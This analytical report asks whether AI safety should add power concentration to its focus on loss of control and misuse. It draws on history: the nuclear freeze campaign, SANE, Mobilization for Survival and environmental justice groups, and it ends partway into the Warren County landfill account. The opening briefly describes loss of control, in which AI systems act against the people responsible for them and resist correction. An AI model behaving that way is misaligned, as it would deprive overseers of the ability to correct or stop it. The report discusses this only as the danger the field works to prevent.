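# Scope broadening in earlier risk movements and what it suggests for AI safety

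## What does it mean for a movement to broaden its scope?

AI safety here means the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. They have worked mostly on loss of control and catastrophic misuse. In loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody can correct or stop them. In catastrophic misuse, a person or group uses AI to build a biological weapon, for instance, or to disable a power grid. Some people in the field now want it to work on power concentration too, in which a few people, firms or governments use AI to gain control that others cannot check. The field has to choose whether to add this danger or keep to the first two.

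The dilution objection is that broadening AI safety to cover more problems weakens its work on the original one. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* leans the other way, suggesting that a community preoccupied with extinction raised the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal.

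People look to earlier movements for guidance because AI safety's own record is short and nobody can rerun it with a different scope. Campaigners against other dangers faced a similar decision about scope, and their votes, budgets and membership figures can be studied. The most relevant cases are the US nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, the environmental justice movement and its dispute with the large environmental organisations, and the Green New Deal, a US programme that joined climate policy to economic and social reform.

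### Four kinds of broadening

A movement broadens its scope when it extends its work beyond its original problem or demand. This can mean at least four different things, and a movement can do any one of them without the others. The four-part division is this report's own, and sociologists divide the subject differently.

Adding demands, or bundling, means putting more policies into the same proposal. The precedent is the Green New Deal, which combined emissions cuts with jobs and health care. An AI bill would do the same if it required safety tests of advanced models and also limited how much computing power one company may own.

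Adding causes means taking on further problems as part of an organisation's mission. The Sierra Club, a large US environmental organisation, did this when it began to work on social as well as environmental questions. A research institute that studies loss of control would add a cause if it opened a programme on how officials might use AI to seize a government.

A movement adds allies when it recruits groups that support its existing demand for different reasons, as the freeze campaign did with its single call for a halt to the nuclear arms race. Similarly, labour unions that worry mainly about the power of employers could back an AI testing law written only with loss of control in mind, without any change to its wording.

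Redefining the problem means arguing that the original danger includes harms or victims that the movement had left out. Environmental justice activists did this when they insisted that pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods was fully an environmental issue. One reader who replied to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* did the same for AI, arguing that it will most likely kill everyone by first creating a dictatorship, an extreme imbalance of power between people, which then turns into something worse.

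These moves have different drawbacks. Adding a demand changes what legislators vote on, while adding a cause changes budgets and hiring. Adding allies leaves the demand alone but changes what the movement can agree on afterwards, so an alliance can be large enough to stop a bill without having one of its own. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a current example, the alliance against a proposed moratorium on US state AI laws. It includes child safety groups and labour unions, and its members range from committed Democrats to the populist right. He thinks the alliance is very good at blocking but hard to turn to another purpose, and that its members agree less on substance.

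Redefinition differs from other kinds of broadening because it disputes the dilution objection's premise that the original problem can be told apart from the addition. If dictatorship is the most likely route to extinction, then someone who works to prevent extinction and starts working to prevent dictatorship has not added a new problem. Studying earlier movements cannot establish whether dictatorship is the most likely route, because that depends on how AI catastrophes would unfold. It can help us understand whether other people accept a redefinition once someone proposes it.

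### Frame extension and its hazards

Sociologists have mostly studied broadening as a change activists make to their message. They call the message a frame, meaning an account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what to do about it and why anyone should join in. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986) drew on field research among two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They argued that people take part only when their own interests, values and beliefs have some link to the organisation's activities and goals, and that activists have to make that link and keep remaking it.

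Snow and colleagues distinguished four ways of doing so. In frame bridging, activists connect groups that already think alike about an issue but have no ties to one another. Frame amplification emphasises values that the audience already holds. Frame transformation replaces old understandings with new ones. Frame extension is the closest to scope broadening, because an organisation widens its message to include concerns that it presumes matter to potential recruits. These processes match the four kinds of broadening above only loosely. Adding allies often involves bridging, and redefining the problem resembles transformation. Frame extension can accompany added demands or causes, but an organisation can also extend its message without changing its work, which is one reason to distinguish frame extension from scope broadening.

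The argument for extension is that activists can reach more social groups with a frame that covers more problems. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the research, cites this as a hypothesis that Gerhards and Rucht drew from two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s. Gerhards and Rucht added that people must find the connection between the problems plausible. The review also cites Noonan's study of Chile, where the left of the 1950s and 1960s spoke only of working-class issues and excluded feminism. In the 1980s, a looser call for a return to democracy could include feminism, and women organised under it against the state.

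Benford and Snow also describe hazards of broadening. Studies of the liturgical movement within the Catholic Church and of the nuclear disarmament movement found that extension brought more internal conflict over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Leaders do not always control the process. Babb's work on the US labour movement between 1866 and 1886 describes constituents who extended the movement's message themselves, in a direction that leaders found unpalatable, which led to instability. Cornfield and Fletcher concluded that pressure from market and political actors partly compelled the American Federation of Labor to extend its frame.

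A movement can also broaden its demands too far for voters. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, repeats an example from Snow and Benford (1988). Organisers of a Californian nuclear freeze referendum at first also called for moving money from nuclear weapons to human needs. When they found in polls that they would lose, they cut the text back to weapons alone, and they won. This is a single ballot, though, and we can't tell from polls taken before the rewrite how much it contributed to the win.

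The same chapter reports Cress and Snow's comparison of fifteen organisations that worked on behalf of homeless people. A clear and coherent account of the problem and the remedy mattered most to whether a group reached its goals. A group that complained of conditions in shelters and asked the service providers to fix them had a good account, while one that blamed "the government" for "homelessness" had a poor one. The finding supports precise demands rather than narrow scope, since an organisation can make several precise demands at once. Broadening puts that precision at risk because a growing coalition drifts towards vague demands, which are easier to agree on.

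The evidence in this literature is weaker than its vocabulary suggests. Benford (1997), one of its founders, complained that researchers on framing had neglected systematic empirical studies, and much of the 2000 review's account of when frames succeed consists of hypotheses. The evidence for the hazards of extension comes from a handful of case studies, which show that these hazards occur but not how often.

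### When a package wins and when it loses

Sensible people can disagree about bundling demands because its effect on support depends on how voters judge a package. Suppose that 60% of voters back demand A, 50% back demand B, and a person's view of one has no bearing on their view of the other. Then 30% back both, 30% back only A, 20% back only B, and 20% back neither. If voters accept a package only when they back both demands, it gets 30% support. If backing either one is enough, it gets 80%.

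| Voters | Share | If people reject a package for one part they dislike | If people accept a package for one part they like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back A and B | 30% | Accept | Accept |
| Back only A | 30% | Reject | Accept |
| Back only B | 20% | Reject | Accept |
| Back neither | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| Total behind the package | | 30% | 80% |

A alone had 60% support. If people reject a package when they dislike any part of it, A and B together get 30%, and the movement loses half its supporters by adding B. If people support a package when they like any part of it, A and B together get 80%, and the movement gains 20 points. People who raise the dilution objection tend to assume the first rule, while advocates of broad coalitions tend to assume the second.

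Real voters fall somewhere between. Half of the electorate in this example likes exactly one of the two demands, and the result depends on how many of them accept the package. If a share *q* of them does, the package's total support is 30 + 50*q* per cent. It beats A alone when *q* is above 0.6 and keeps a majority when *q* is above 0.4. A campaign could therefore lose ten points by bundling and still hold half the electorate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable B is.

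The assumption of independence also matters, because political opinions are often correlated. If everyone who backs B already backs A, then 50% back both and only 60% back at least one, so bundling can lose ten points but can't gain any. If the two groups of supporters overlap as little as possible, 10% back both and everybody backs at least one. Adding a demand that existing supporters already like is therefore fairly safe but wins few people over, while adding one that appeals to different people can bring large gains or large losses.

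Which rule a voter follows depends on how strongly they feel about each demand. A person who cares a great deal about A and mildly dislikes B will take the package, and a person with the opposite balance will not. Bundling can therefore help unpopular causes win. If two demands each have 30% support, again independent of one another, both fail separately, but together they get 51%, provided that everyone who wants either one wants it enough to accept the other.

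Intensity also affects how many of the people who approve of a movement will act for it. Benford and Snow take from Klandermans the distinction between building agreement and getting people to act on it. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 people approve of A, and 2% of those would volunteer, which makes 12 volunteers. Suppose the movement adds B, and only the 300 who like both still approve, but 10% of them would now volunteer because the wider programme excites them. Approval has halved, but the number of volunteers has risen from 12 to 30. An organisation that depends on volunteers would call that a success, but one trying to win a referendum would not.

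Opponents also respond when a movement broadens its scope, which the calculation so far has ignored. B may threaten an industry that had no quarrel with A, and the industry will then campaign against the whole package. If it talks a quarter of A's supporters out of their view, A's support falls from 60% to 45%, and it may stay there after the movement drops B. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes roughly this happening with climate change. In its account, industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades presenting the issue as left-wing, and when climate activists spoke up on other causes, wavering Republicans concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked. The essay gives no measurements for this. A commenter objected that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action, which at least shows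 that the pattern is not the same everywhere.

Narrow demands also provoke opposition. In the essay's own account, carbon taxes provoked the industries before anyone added a second cause. Benford and Snow note that hostile messages put activists on the defensive for a time but also often force them to spell out their proposals more clearly. They give the example of the Chinese students of 1989, who expected the state to call them counterrevolutionary and so narrowed their message in advance, keeping their demands reformist and their tactics close to traditional ideas of devotion and self-sacrifice. The 60% for A alone is therefore not fixed either, because it is the figure before anyone with money opposes A.

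### Focus and support

Arguments about broadening often conflate focus and support, which can move in opposite directions. Focus is the share of a movement's money, staff time, public message and bargaining effort that goes to its original aim. Support covers public approval, membership, donations, allied organisations and legislative votes. These forms of support don't always move together, as approval and volunteers did not above, so it helps to specify which one is meant.

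Because focus is a share, it can fall while work on the original aim grows. Suppose an organisation spends its whole budget of $10 million on one problem. It then takes on a second problem, attracts new donors, and splits a budget of $25 million evenly between the two. Its focus has fallen by half, but spending on the original problem has risen to $12.5 million. Spending on the original problem grows only if the budget grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks, so if the share halves, the budget must more than double. If donors give the same total whatever the scope, every dollar for the second problem comes out of the first, and the dilution objection is correct about money.

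Message and bargaining effort do not expand in this way. A legislator who gives campaigners twenty minutes will not give them fifty just because their budget has grown. In a negotiation, a group with two demands may have to give one up, possibly the original one. *Protesters on message* (Ketelaars, 2017) makes a related theoretical point about demonstrations, that protesters who share the same concerns should send politicians a clearer and stronger signal and so have a better chance of success. The logic is sound for a single march. Over a longer campaign, a clear signal from few people competes with a less clear one from many, and the theory alone cannot establish which signal politicians will heed.

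A movement can also lose support by keeping its focus narrow, when members who joined for a neighbouring concern drift off or allies find nothing in the programme for themselves. Some of these losses are avoidable, because a movement and its organisations need not have the same scope. Haines, in a study that Benford and Snow summarise, found that the US movement against the death penalty had split into two wings. One campaigned for abolition and the other went to court to save individual clients. Each kept to its own task and recognised that it needed the other. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, wants something similar for AI safety policy, arguing that a field with more varied institutions and policies could take more chances and would be less vulnerable strategically. Power concentration could then have its own organisations, and those working on loss of control could leave it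 alone. This would protect staff time and budgets well, but reputation less well, since outsiders may not bother to tell one AI safety group from another.

Focus and support are harder to trace in the historical record than to define. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* draws on surveys of US peace organisations in 1988 and 1992 and finds that their emphasis moved from bilateral frames such as the nuclear freeze towards broader and more radical ones while the movement was shrinking. This does not prove the dilution objection, because the Cold War ended between the two surveys, which removed much of the threat that had drawn people to the movement and made a demand addressed to two superpowers look out of date. The groups may have lost members because they broadened, or broadened because the old demand had stopped bringing members in. The moderates may also have left first, leaving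 radicals who had held the wider view all along.

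## What did the nuclear freeze gain and lose by keeping to one demand?

The peace organisations that shrank between 1988 and 1992 had belonged to a far larger movement a few years before. In 1982 more than 11 million Americans voted for one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze organisers deliberately kept to that demand and argued about it for years with allies who wanted more. Two earlier anti-nuclear campaigns had run into trouble over scope, SANE after it got the treaty it wanted and Mobilization for Survival after it took on a second problem.

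### SANE and Mobilization for Survival

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957 as a campaign to stop nuclear tests, whose radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. Its founders expected to run a small organisation that lobbied politicians and educated the public, but local activists set up 175 chapters with 4,000 to 7,000 active volunteers, according to *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman 1994), a comparison of three American peace campaigns. SANE declined sharply after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 banning all but underground tests. A few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept it alive, and it later joined the liberal wing of the protests against the Vietnam War.

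SANE had won a real concession, but the superpowers kept their weapons and went on testing them underground. People who had joined because of fallout had got what they wanted. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes this as a common result of victory, in which those who cared only about the settled issue leave and the rest have to agree on what to do next. A broader SANE might have kept more of its members after 1963, but it might also have attracted fewer of them, because someone could worry about fallout without having any view on disarmament.

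Mobilization for Survival had the opposite problem. Long-standing peace groups set it up in 1977 as an umbrella coalition, hoping to draw on the energy of local activists new to the movement. Many of these activists cared most about nuclear power stations. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) recall in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* that reactors were then the more popular target. They estimate that a demonstration against civil nuclear power brought 150,000 people to Washington in May 1979. Organisers of the movement against nuclear power often shunned disarmers as politically compromising or kooky.

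The coalition grew after it took up nuclear power as a cause, but its founders lost control of the agenda. According to Kretschmer, the local activists who joined soon formed the majority and attracted far more press coverage than the founders. They pushed the coalition towards opposing everything nuclear, while the founders had wanted to concentrate on weapons and war. The older groups complained that the newcomers had no coherent plan, and the newcomers did not want routine political concerns to constrain them.

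### Why Forsberg asked for only one thing

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. In mid-1979 she suggested that they unite behind two aims, a nuclear freeze and a policy of military nonintervention. By December, when she spoke at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, she had dropped nonintervention. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told the groups there that they were already asking the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. If they asked both superpowers to stop, she said, the great majority of Americans would agree with them completely.

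Forsberg wrote this up as the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a four-page proposal that her institute and three religious peace organisations published in April 1980. She told a reporter for Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Cortright (2024) argues in *Peace Movements and Policy* that asking both countries to stop deflected the charge that the campaign was anti-American or communist-inspired.

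The freeze also had a military rationale, which Forsberg set out in her Scientific American article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*. The two arsenals were roughly equal, and a mutual halt would keep them so. It would also stop each side from building counterforce weapons, which can destroy an opponent's missiles before launch and so tempt a nervous government to fire first. She thought the halt had to cover testing, production and deployment together, because satellites and inspectors could verify a complete stop more easily than a partial one. The single demand was therefore very large, since accepting it would have required both governments to close down all their programmes for new nuclear weapons.

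The same idea had reached western Massachusetts by another route. Randy Kehler, an organiser at a local peace centre who became the campaign's first national coordinator, described this in a 1987 interview, WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*. The Senate was then debating SALT II, a treaty that would have limited long-range weapons with complicated numerical ceilings. Peace activists hated to oppose it but doubted it would achieve much. When Kehler heard of a proposed amendment for a complete mutual halt, he thought it was something he could put to a neighbour. He and other activists got it onto the November 1980 ballot in 62 towns.

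Neither Kehler nor Forsberg thought a freeze was enough. Forsberg had begun with two aims, and Kehler said the arms race had raised questions for his group about the whole country's conduct in the world. They presented the freeze as a first step, after which the two governments could negotiate reductions. The campaign's leaders narrowed what they asked for but kept their wider beliefs, which is the pattern of adding allies behind an unchanged demand.

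Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then educate the wider public, particularly "Middle America", and finally take the issue into elections. Kehler told WGBH that Washington came last because activists with experience of earlier movements expected to lose badly there without strong local support. The organisers also turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis, to look less like a fringe cause.

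### What the single demand won

Groups calling themselves freeze groups formed faster than the staff in St. Louis could list them. Kehler recalled a first-year budget of about $40,000. At its height, by Kleidman's figures, the national organisation had $1.3 million a year and 25 paid staff, and some 1,800 local chapters had between 45,000 and 72,000 volunteers, roughly ten times as many as SANE had.

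The campaign also put its demand to a vote more often than almost any other protest movement has. In the autumn of 1982, about a third of the US electorate could vote on it. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, which is based on the Reagan White House's files, Maar treats California's Proposition 12 as the most prominent of these votes because California was the most populous state and Reagan's home.

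| Date | Who voted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | 59 for the freeze | Wittner |
| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | 159 for the freeze | Wittner |
| August 1982 | US House of Representatives | Lost by one vote, as Kehler recalled it | WGBH |
| September and November 1982 | Ten states | Nine for the freeze | Wittner |
| November 1982 | California, one of the ten | 52% to 48% for the freeze | Maar |
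| May 1983 | US House, on an amended text | 278 to 149 for the resolution | Cortright |
| November 1983 | US Senate | Rejected | Maar |

The freeze won endorsements from groups that had seldom supported peace campaigns. By Wittner's account, all the major religious bodies in the country except the fundamentalist denominations supported it, and so did 25 national unions, the American Nurses Association, the US Conference of Mayors and more than 370 city councils. Many of the national organisations had never taken a position on defence before. Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72% and opposition 20%, almost the same as the year before.

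Much of the freeze's support came from people who disagreed with the peace movement about nearly everything else. Reagan carried most of western Massachusetts in 1980 on the same day that its voters backed the freeze by about two to one. Kehler thought that Reagan and the freeze had each won his own town by close to that margin. A Gallup poll found evangelical Christians in favour by more than three to one, although the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell was campaigning hard against the freeze. This is what one would expect if people reject a package because they dislike one part of it, since the freeze had only one part and that part was hard to dislike.

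The Catholic bishops' stance on abortion shows how an extra demand could have driven away some of the freeze's supporters. In 1982 and 1983 the bishops drafted a pastoral letter that denounced the arms race, but also condemned abortion and asked peace activists who disagreed with them about it to think again. The Californian coalition for Proposition 12 included both Catholic bishops and feminists, so taking any position on abortion would probably have lost it one or the other. People around the White House saw an opportunity to use the issue against the freeze. Maar found an anonymous memo from December 1982 that proposed pushing the abortion issue because the bishops were divided over whether it or the freeze mattered more. Opponents of a narrow campaign can try to widen the argument, and the campaign's best defence is to have no position on the topic they choose.

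Support was also shallower than it looked from the totals. A Newsweek poll in early 1982 found 60% in favour of a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign. In California, opponents ran television advertisements with the actor Charlton Heston, and Reagan attacked the idea. A proposal that usually polled around 70% won there by four points. Kehler concluded that what people prefer and what they will act on "are two very different things".

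Supporting the freeze required the least commitment in the House of Representatives. Cortright traces how the resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 in 15 months as members added qualifications. The campaign had called for an immediate halt, but by the end the House was only urging the president to decide "when and how" to freeze. Leon Panetta, a Democrat from California, told colleagues that hawks and doves alike could read whatever they wanted into the text. The resolution was also not binding. Within weeks the House voted money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and furious activists began using the name "Freeze Phonies" for members who had voted for both.

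Kehler thought that the amendments had left the freeze basically intact but that the support for it was hollow. He guessed that fewer than 100 of the members who voted for the resolution, and perhaps only 50, really believed in a freeze. The rest could please their constituents without giving anything up. Cortright judges that the vote helped the movement on balance, since the press reported it as a shift in the government's position and the White House drew attention to the resolution by fighting it so hard. Both can be right, because the vote brought publicity but changed no weapons programme.

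### The dispute over what the problem was

Many of the older peace groups thought the freeze was too narrow. Kretschmer describes their disagreement with the newcomers of the early 1980s, most of whom had joined because they feared nuclear war. The newcomers wanted a moderate campaign that concentrated on nuclear weapons and elections, and argued that other issues could only divide the movement and waste its chance of achieving one main goal. The older radical groups replied that the arms race was a symptom, and that even a successful freeze would leave in place the other conditions that lead to war.

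Whether this redefinition of the problem is a good one depends on how nuclear wars start. If they grow out of foreign interventions and an economy that profits from weapons, a halt to the arms race would treat the symptom and might not last. If a war could start through a false alarm in a crisis, fewer destabilising weapons would make the world safer even if nothing else changed. Forsberg argued in her article that a freeze would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, so she did not need to deny that the arms race had deeper causes. The two sides also needed each other, because three of the older peace organisations had helped to publish the Call.

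The quarrel surfaced in the committee that planned the rally of 12 June 1982 in New York, timed to coincide with a United Nations session on disarmament. *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters*, in The Nation, reports that the committee worked for 18 months and struggled over whether to address US military intervention more directly and how to bring more people of colour into its leadership. A group of mainly Black organisations formed the Third World and Progressive People's Coalition, which demanded unilateral nuclear disarmament, an end to US military aggression in Central America and an end to racism in the United States. *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*, in HuffPost, makes a much harsher charge than The Nation does, saying that the official committee, which consisted mostly of traditional peace groups, did not want minority groups to take part at all.

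The dispute was public by spring. The UCLA Asian American Studies Center holds a clipping from 20 April 1982 headlined "War in Peace: The Fight for Position in New York's June 12 Disarmament Rally". Intondi, whose book covers the rally, says it almost did not happen. According to a summary of his account by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, organisers could not agree on whether to keep to nuclear disarmament or link it to struggles against racism and other forms of militarism. Those who wanted to link them persuaded the rest that the issues could not be separated.

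The Daily Tar Heel (1982), a student newspaper in North Carolina, reported before the march that the marchers would call for a freeze, reductions in nuclear weapons and a shift of military budgets to human needs, and would also challenge Reagan to stop intervening in the Third World. The committee could oppose racism and intervention while still demanding a freeze, but it did not adopt everything the Third World coalition wanted. In particular, it left out unilateral disarmament. That would have contradicted the freeze, whose appeal depended on both sides stopping together.

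Between 750,000 and a million people came to the rally, the largest political demonstration in American history until then. The freeze movement's biggest crowd therefore came to an event with a wider programme than the campaign's own. Kehler said that calling it a freeze event would be a distortion, though he had no doubt that the freeze was the lead issue. The Californian organisers who cut human needs from their ballot measure had to win half the voters, whereas a rally needs only people who care enough to travel, so a wider programme may suit a rally better than a referendum. The rally is still weak evidence for breadth, because nobody knows how many people came for the human needs half of the slogan, and a narrower march that summer, when fear of nuclear war was high, might have been just as large.

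*Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (Benford, 1993) examines 51 such disputes among disarmament groups, about what the problem was, what to do about it, or how to present the case to the public. According to Kretschmer's summary, Benford found that factional conflict was inevitable once groups ranged from radical to moderate in their views of the core issues. The most radical and most moderate groups had the most conflict, both internally and with other groups, and eventually fell apart when they could not resolve it. This counts against the hope that a movement can comfortably hold both positions. It does not show that a single demand prevents such conflict, because the freeze had one and its supporters still fought.

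Some of those fights had little to do with scope. Moderates in the freeze movement wanted polite lobbying, while radicals broke into secure sites to pour their own blood on weapons. In California, grassroots activists resented the businessman Harold Willens, who paid for much of the campaign and ran it like a company from Los Angeles. Kretschmer also cites Maguire's study of the British anti-nuclear movement, whose basic disagreements existed from the start but became conspicuous only once the movement was in decline. Conflict can therefore be mistaken for the cause of a movement's collapse.

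### Why the campaign declined

The Freeze Campaign lost chapters, volunteers and staff after the House vote of 1983 and Reagan's re-election in 1984. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983. Kehler dated the campaign's decline to the election, although the national conference a month later was the largest yet. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and the joint organisation later became Peace Action.

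The activists broadened their agenda over time. Maar notes that the organisation formed by the campaign's merger with SANE worked on a wide array of issues. By 1987, many people who had worked hard on the freeze were putting most of their effort into stopping US aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Forsberg came to argue, in a speech recorded in Pacifica Radio Archives' *Randall Forsberg on Broadening the Anti-Nuclear Movement*, that anti-nuclear activism should become a more general peace movement. The campaign had been declining for about two years when it merged with SANE, so the merger and the wider agenda that followed cannot have started the decline. They may have made recovery harder, or they may have given the remaining activists a reason to stay.

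Having only one demand may have caused the Freeze Campaign's decline. Members of a single-demand group have little to do once politicians have blocked the demand or appear to have met it, and SANE had shrunk after 1963 for much the same reason. Kleidman's comparison of SANE, the Freeze Campaign and the Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936 and 1937 fits this explanation but cannot confirm it. All three started fast, succeeded early and declined quickly, and all three aimed to reach one or two goals in a limited time. Because none of them was broad, the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few goals from the effect of planning a short campaign.

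Meyer's *How to Save the World* connects narrowness to the other explanations. Movements against nuclear weapons, he argues, grow around simple demands that fit on a placard. They shrink when political institutions appear able to manage the danger, because protest then seems less urgent, even if nobody has solved the problem. On this view, a simple demand attracts people quickly, but they can stop protesting once officials respond with something that sounds similar enough.

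Reagan did begin to use language similar to the movement's. He had taken office with plans for a large nuclear build-up, and his officials talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. From April 1982, soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Maar found that a White House aide, James Cicconi, had argued that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the language of the freeze. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield soon nicknamed Star Wars. Kehler laughed at the idea until he saw a promotional film for it at the 1984 Republican convention. Most of the film presented his own case, that nuclear deterrence was morally and economically bankrupt, and he thought for a moment that someone had put on the wrong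 reel. By then polls showed support for the shield nearly as high as support for the freeze.

The best argument in hindsight for the older peace groups is that Reagan could appeal to the fear of nuclear war, but he could hardly have adopted a demand to cut the military budget and stop intervening in Central America. He would, however, have had a much easier time turning voters against that demand. He was also helped by the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September 1983, after which Americans grew less willing to trust any agreement that depended on Moscow.

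The freeze campaign never added a cause, but it still lost control of its message to members of Congress who only partly agreed with it. Forsberg and Sommaripa had planned to reach electoral politics last, but in March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield decided to introduce a freeze resolution. Kehler and Forsberg worried that this was too early for their strategy, but felt they could not refuse. Kleidman reports that some sympathetic critics think the staff gave up leadership of the campaign to politicians after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984. Kehler instead thought the campaign began to lose its way when activists broke the freeze into smaller pieces that Congress might accept, because then nobody was left to hold out for the whole freeze.

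The alliance with the Democrats went wrong in 1984. All of the party's major presidential candidates endorsed the freeze, the party put it in its platform, and the campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter, sent thousands of volunteers to help Walter Mondale and congressional candidates. Mondale told peace leaders in private what they wanted to hear and then, by Kehler's account, hedged in front of general audiences and tried to sound tough in the debates. Reagan came across as the peace candidate and won easily. Maar concludes that the movement lost its message by trying to appeal to everyone and by tying itself to politicians who could endorse a freeze one week and vote for the MX missile the next.

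That alliance also worked against the bipartisan appeal that had made the freeze popular. Outside Washington, Republicans and Democrats had supported it in similar numbers, and many of them had also supported Reagan. Few supporters were going to choose a president based on the freeze. A narrow demand can attract people from both parties because they can support it without giving up other loyalties, but for the same reason it may change few votes.

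Of these explanations, the responses of Reagan and Congress best fit the timing of the campaign's decline. The campaign was growing in 1982 and shrinking in 1985 with the same demand, so the demand's narrowness alone cannot explain the change. The narrowness probably mattered indirectly, by making the freeze easy for Congress to endorse without consequences and easy for Reagan to imitate.

### Did the freeze win after 1984?

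Historians and activists disagree about how much of a defeat this was. In his book *Freeze!* (2021), as Cortright quotes it, Maar wrote that Reagan's victory did "irreparable damage" to the Freeze Campaign. Cortright, who has some stake in the answer because he directed SANE at the time, replies that the movement stayed active and went on to win important changes in policy. They disagree partly because Maar was describing the organisation, which did wither, while Cortright means the wider disarmament movement. Cortright says that membership growth at SANE, the Council for a Livable World and similar groups peaked in 1986, when the Freeze Campaign was already in decline. In his earlier paper, Maar himself denied that the freeze had been a failure, since it had alarmed the White House and spread its ideas through society.

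Cortright's first piece of evidence is the MX missile. The original plan was to move 200 missiles around a vast area of Utah and Nevada. Peace groups, ranchers, Native American communities, environmentalists and taxpayer organisations all opposed the plan, and the Mormon church publicly opposed deploying the missile. The government gave up the mobile plan. In December 1982 Congress withheld money to build the first missiles until there was an acceptable way to base them. Cockburn and Ridgeway called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze movement. After years of further votes, Congress settled on 50 missiles in 1985.

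Some activists asked at the time why anyone should campaign against one missile, the MX, when the freeze would stop them all. Cortright answers that a clear and winnable objective builds the skill and morale for larger ones. The MX campaign had a narrower demand than the freeze and a remarkably mixed set of allies, so its limited success supports adding allies but not adding demands. The case was unusually favourable, though, because the missile was what Cortright himself calls low-hanging fruit, a scheme so unwieldy that it might have collapsed on its own.

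After the disappointing House vote of 1983, freeze activists turned to a "quick freeze", concentrating on a test ban because they believed that weapons nobody could test would not get built. In 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, but the Senate did not follow. In 1992 both chambers passed a nine-month testing moratorium, with an end to all testing after 1996. The US government extended the moratorium and helped negotiate a worldwide test ban treaty. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty, but the United States has kept to the moratorium.

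Cortright's remaining example is the 1987 INF treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. European protesters had marched for this, opposing the missiles of both sides. But Reagan had made the same proposal in 1981, and most observers then saw it as a way to stall negotiations, since he expected the Soviets to refuse. The treaty therefore followed a White House proposal as well as the protesters' demand, and the protests most directly concerned with those missiles took place in Europe.

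Wittner, who makes the largest claims, argues that the movement and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev together constrained Reagan and his successor, and that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. As evidence, he cites Gorbachev's statement that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev did often meet leaders of the Western movement, but he also had good diplomatic reasons to flatter Western protesters, so his statement cannot settle how much they influenced him.

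Meyer argues that the question can't be settled from the record either, because politicians seldom admit that protesters changed their minds, particularly on national security. Their memoirs and interviews are therefore poor evidence, and researchers have to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. Reagan's change of tone meets this test fairly well. It began in 1982, three years before Gorbachev came to power, and White House papers from the same months show officials discussing how to undercut the freeze.

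The later agreements are harder to credit to the freeze. Reagan and the Soviet leadership never negotiated the bilateral halt that Forsberg asked for, and Kehler said the campaign had clearly failed in its original aim of stopping the arms race within five years. The reductions that followed depended on Gorbachev, and no American campaign had brought him to power. The testing moratorium has the strongest link to the freeze, because some of the same activists pursued it from 1983 onwards. But its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with $500 million for a physics project in Texas, George H. W. Bush's home state, and Bush signed the bill reluctantly. The Soviet Union had broken up nine months earlier, so it is impossible to tell whether the bill would have become law during the Cold War.

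## Why did environmental justice groups challenge the large environmental organisations, and what changed?

When the older peace groups told the freeze organisers that they had mistaken a symptom for the problem, the organisers mostly carried on as before. In 1990 the largest American environmental organisations faced a similar criticism, which they found harder to ignore. Black, Latino and Native American activists wrote to them that their view of pollution left out the people who lived with it. These activists worked for environmental justice, the principle that no community should bear more pollution, or have less say over it, because its residents are poor or belong to a minority.

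### From a North Carolina landfill to a national study

In the summer of 1978, men illegally dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that can cause cancer, along 240 miles of roads in North Carolina. The state decided to bury about 60,000 tons of contaminated soil at Afton, a rural community in Warren County where 60% of the residents were Black. A UNC Libraries exhibition, prepared with people who took part in the protests, describes what followed. Residents tried for four years to stop the landfill in court. When the trucks came in 1982, a broader coalition tried to block them. Police made more than 500 arrests in seven weeks, and the state still delivered more than 7,000 truckloads. According to the Exchange Project's *Warren County*, the site did not meet federal guidelines for hazardous waste landfills.

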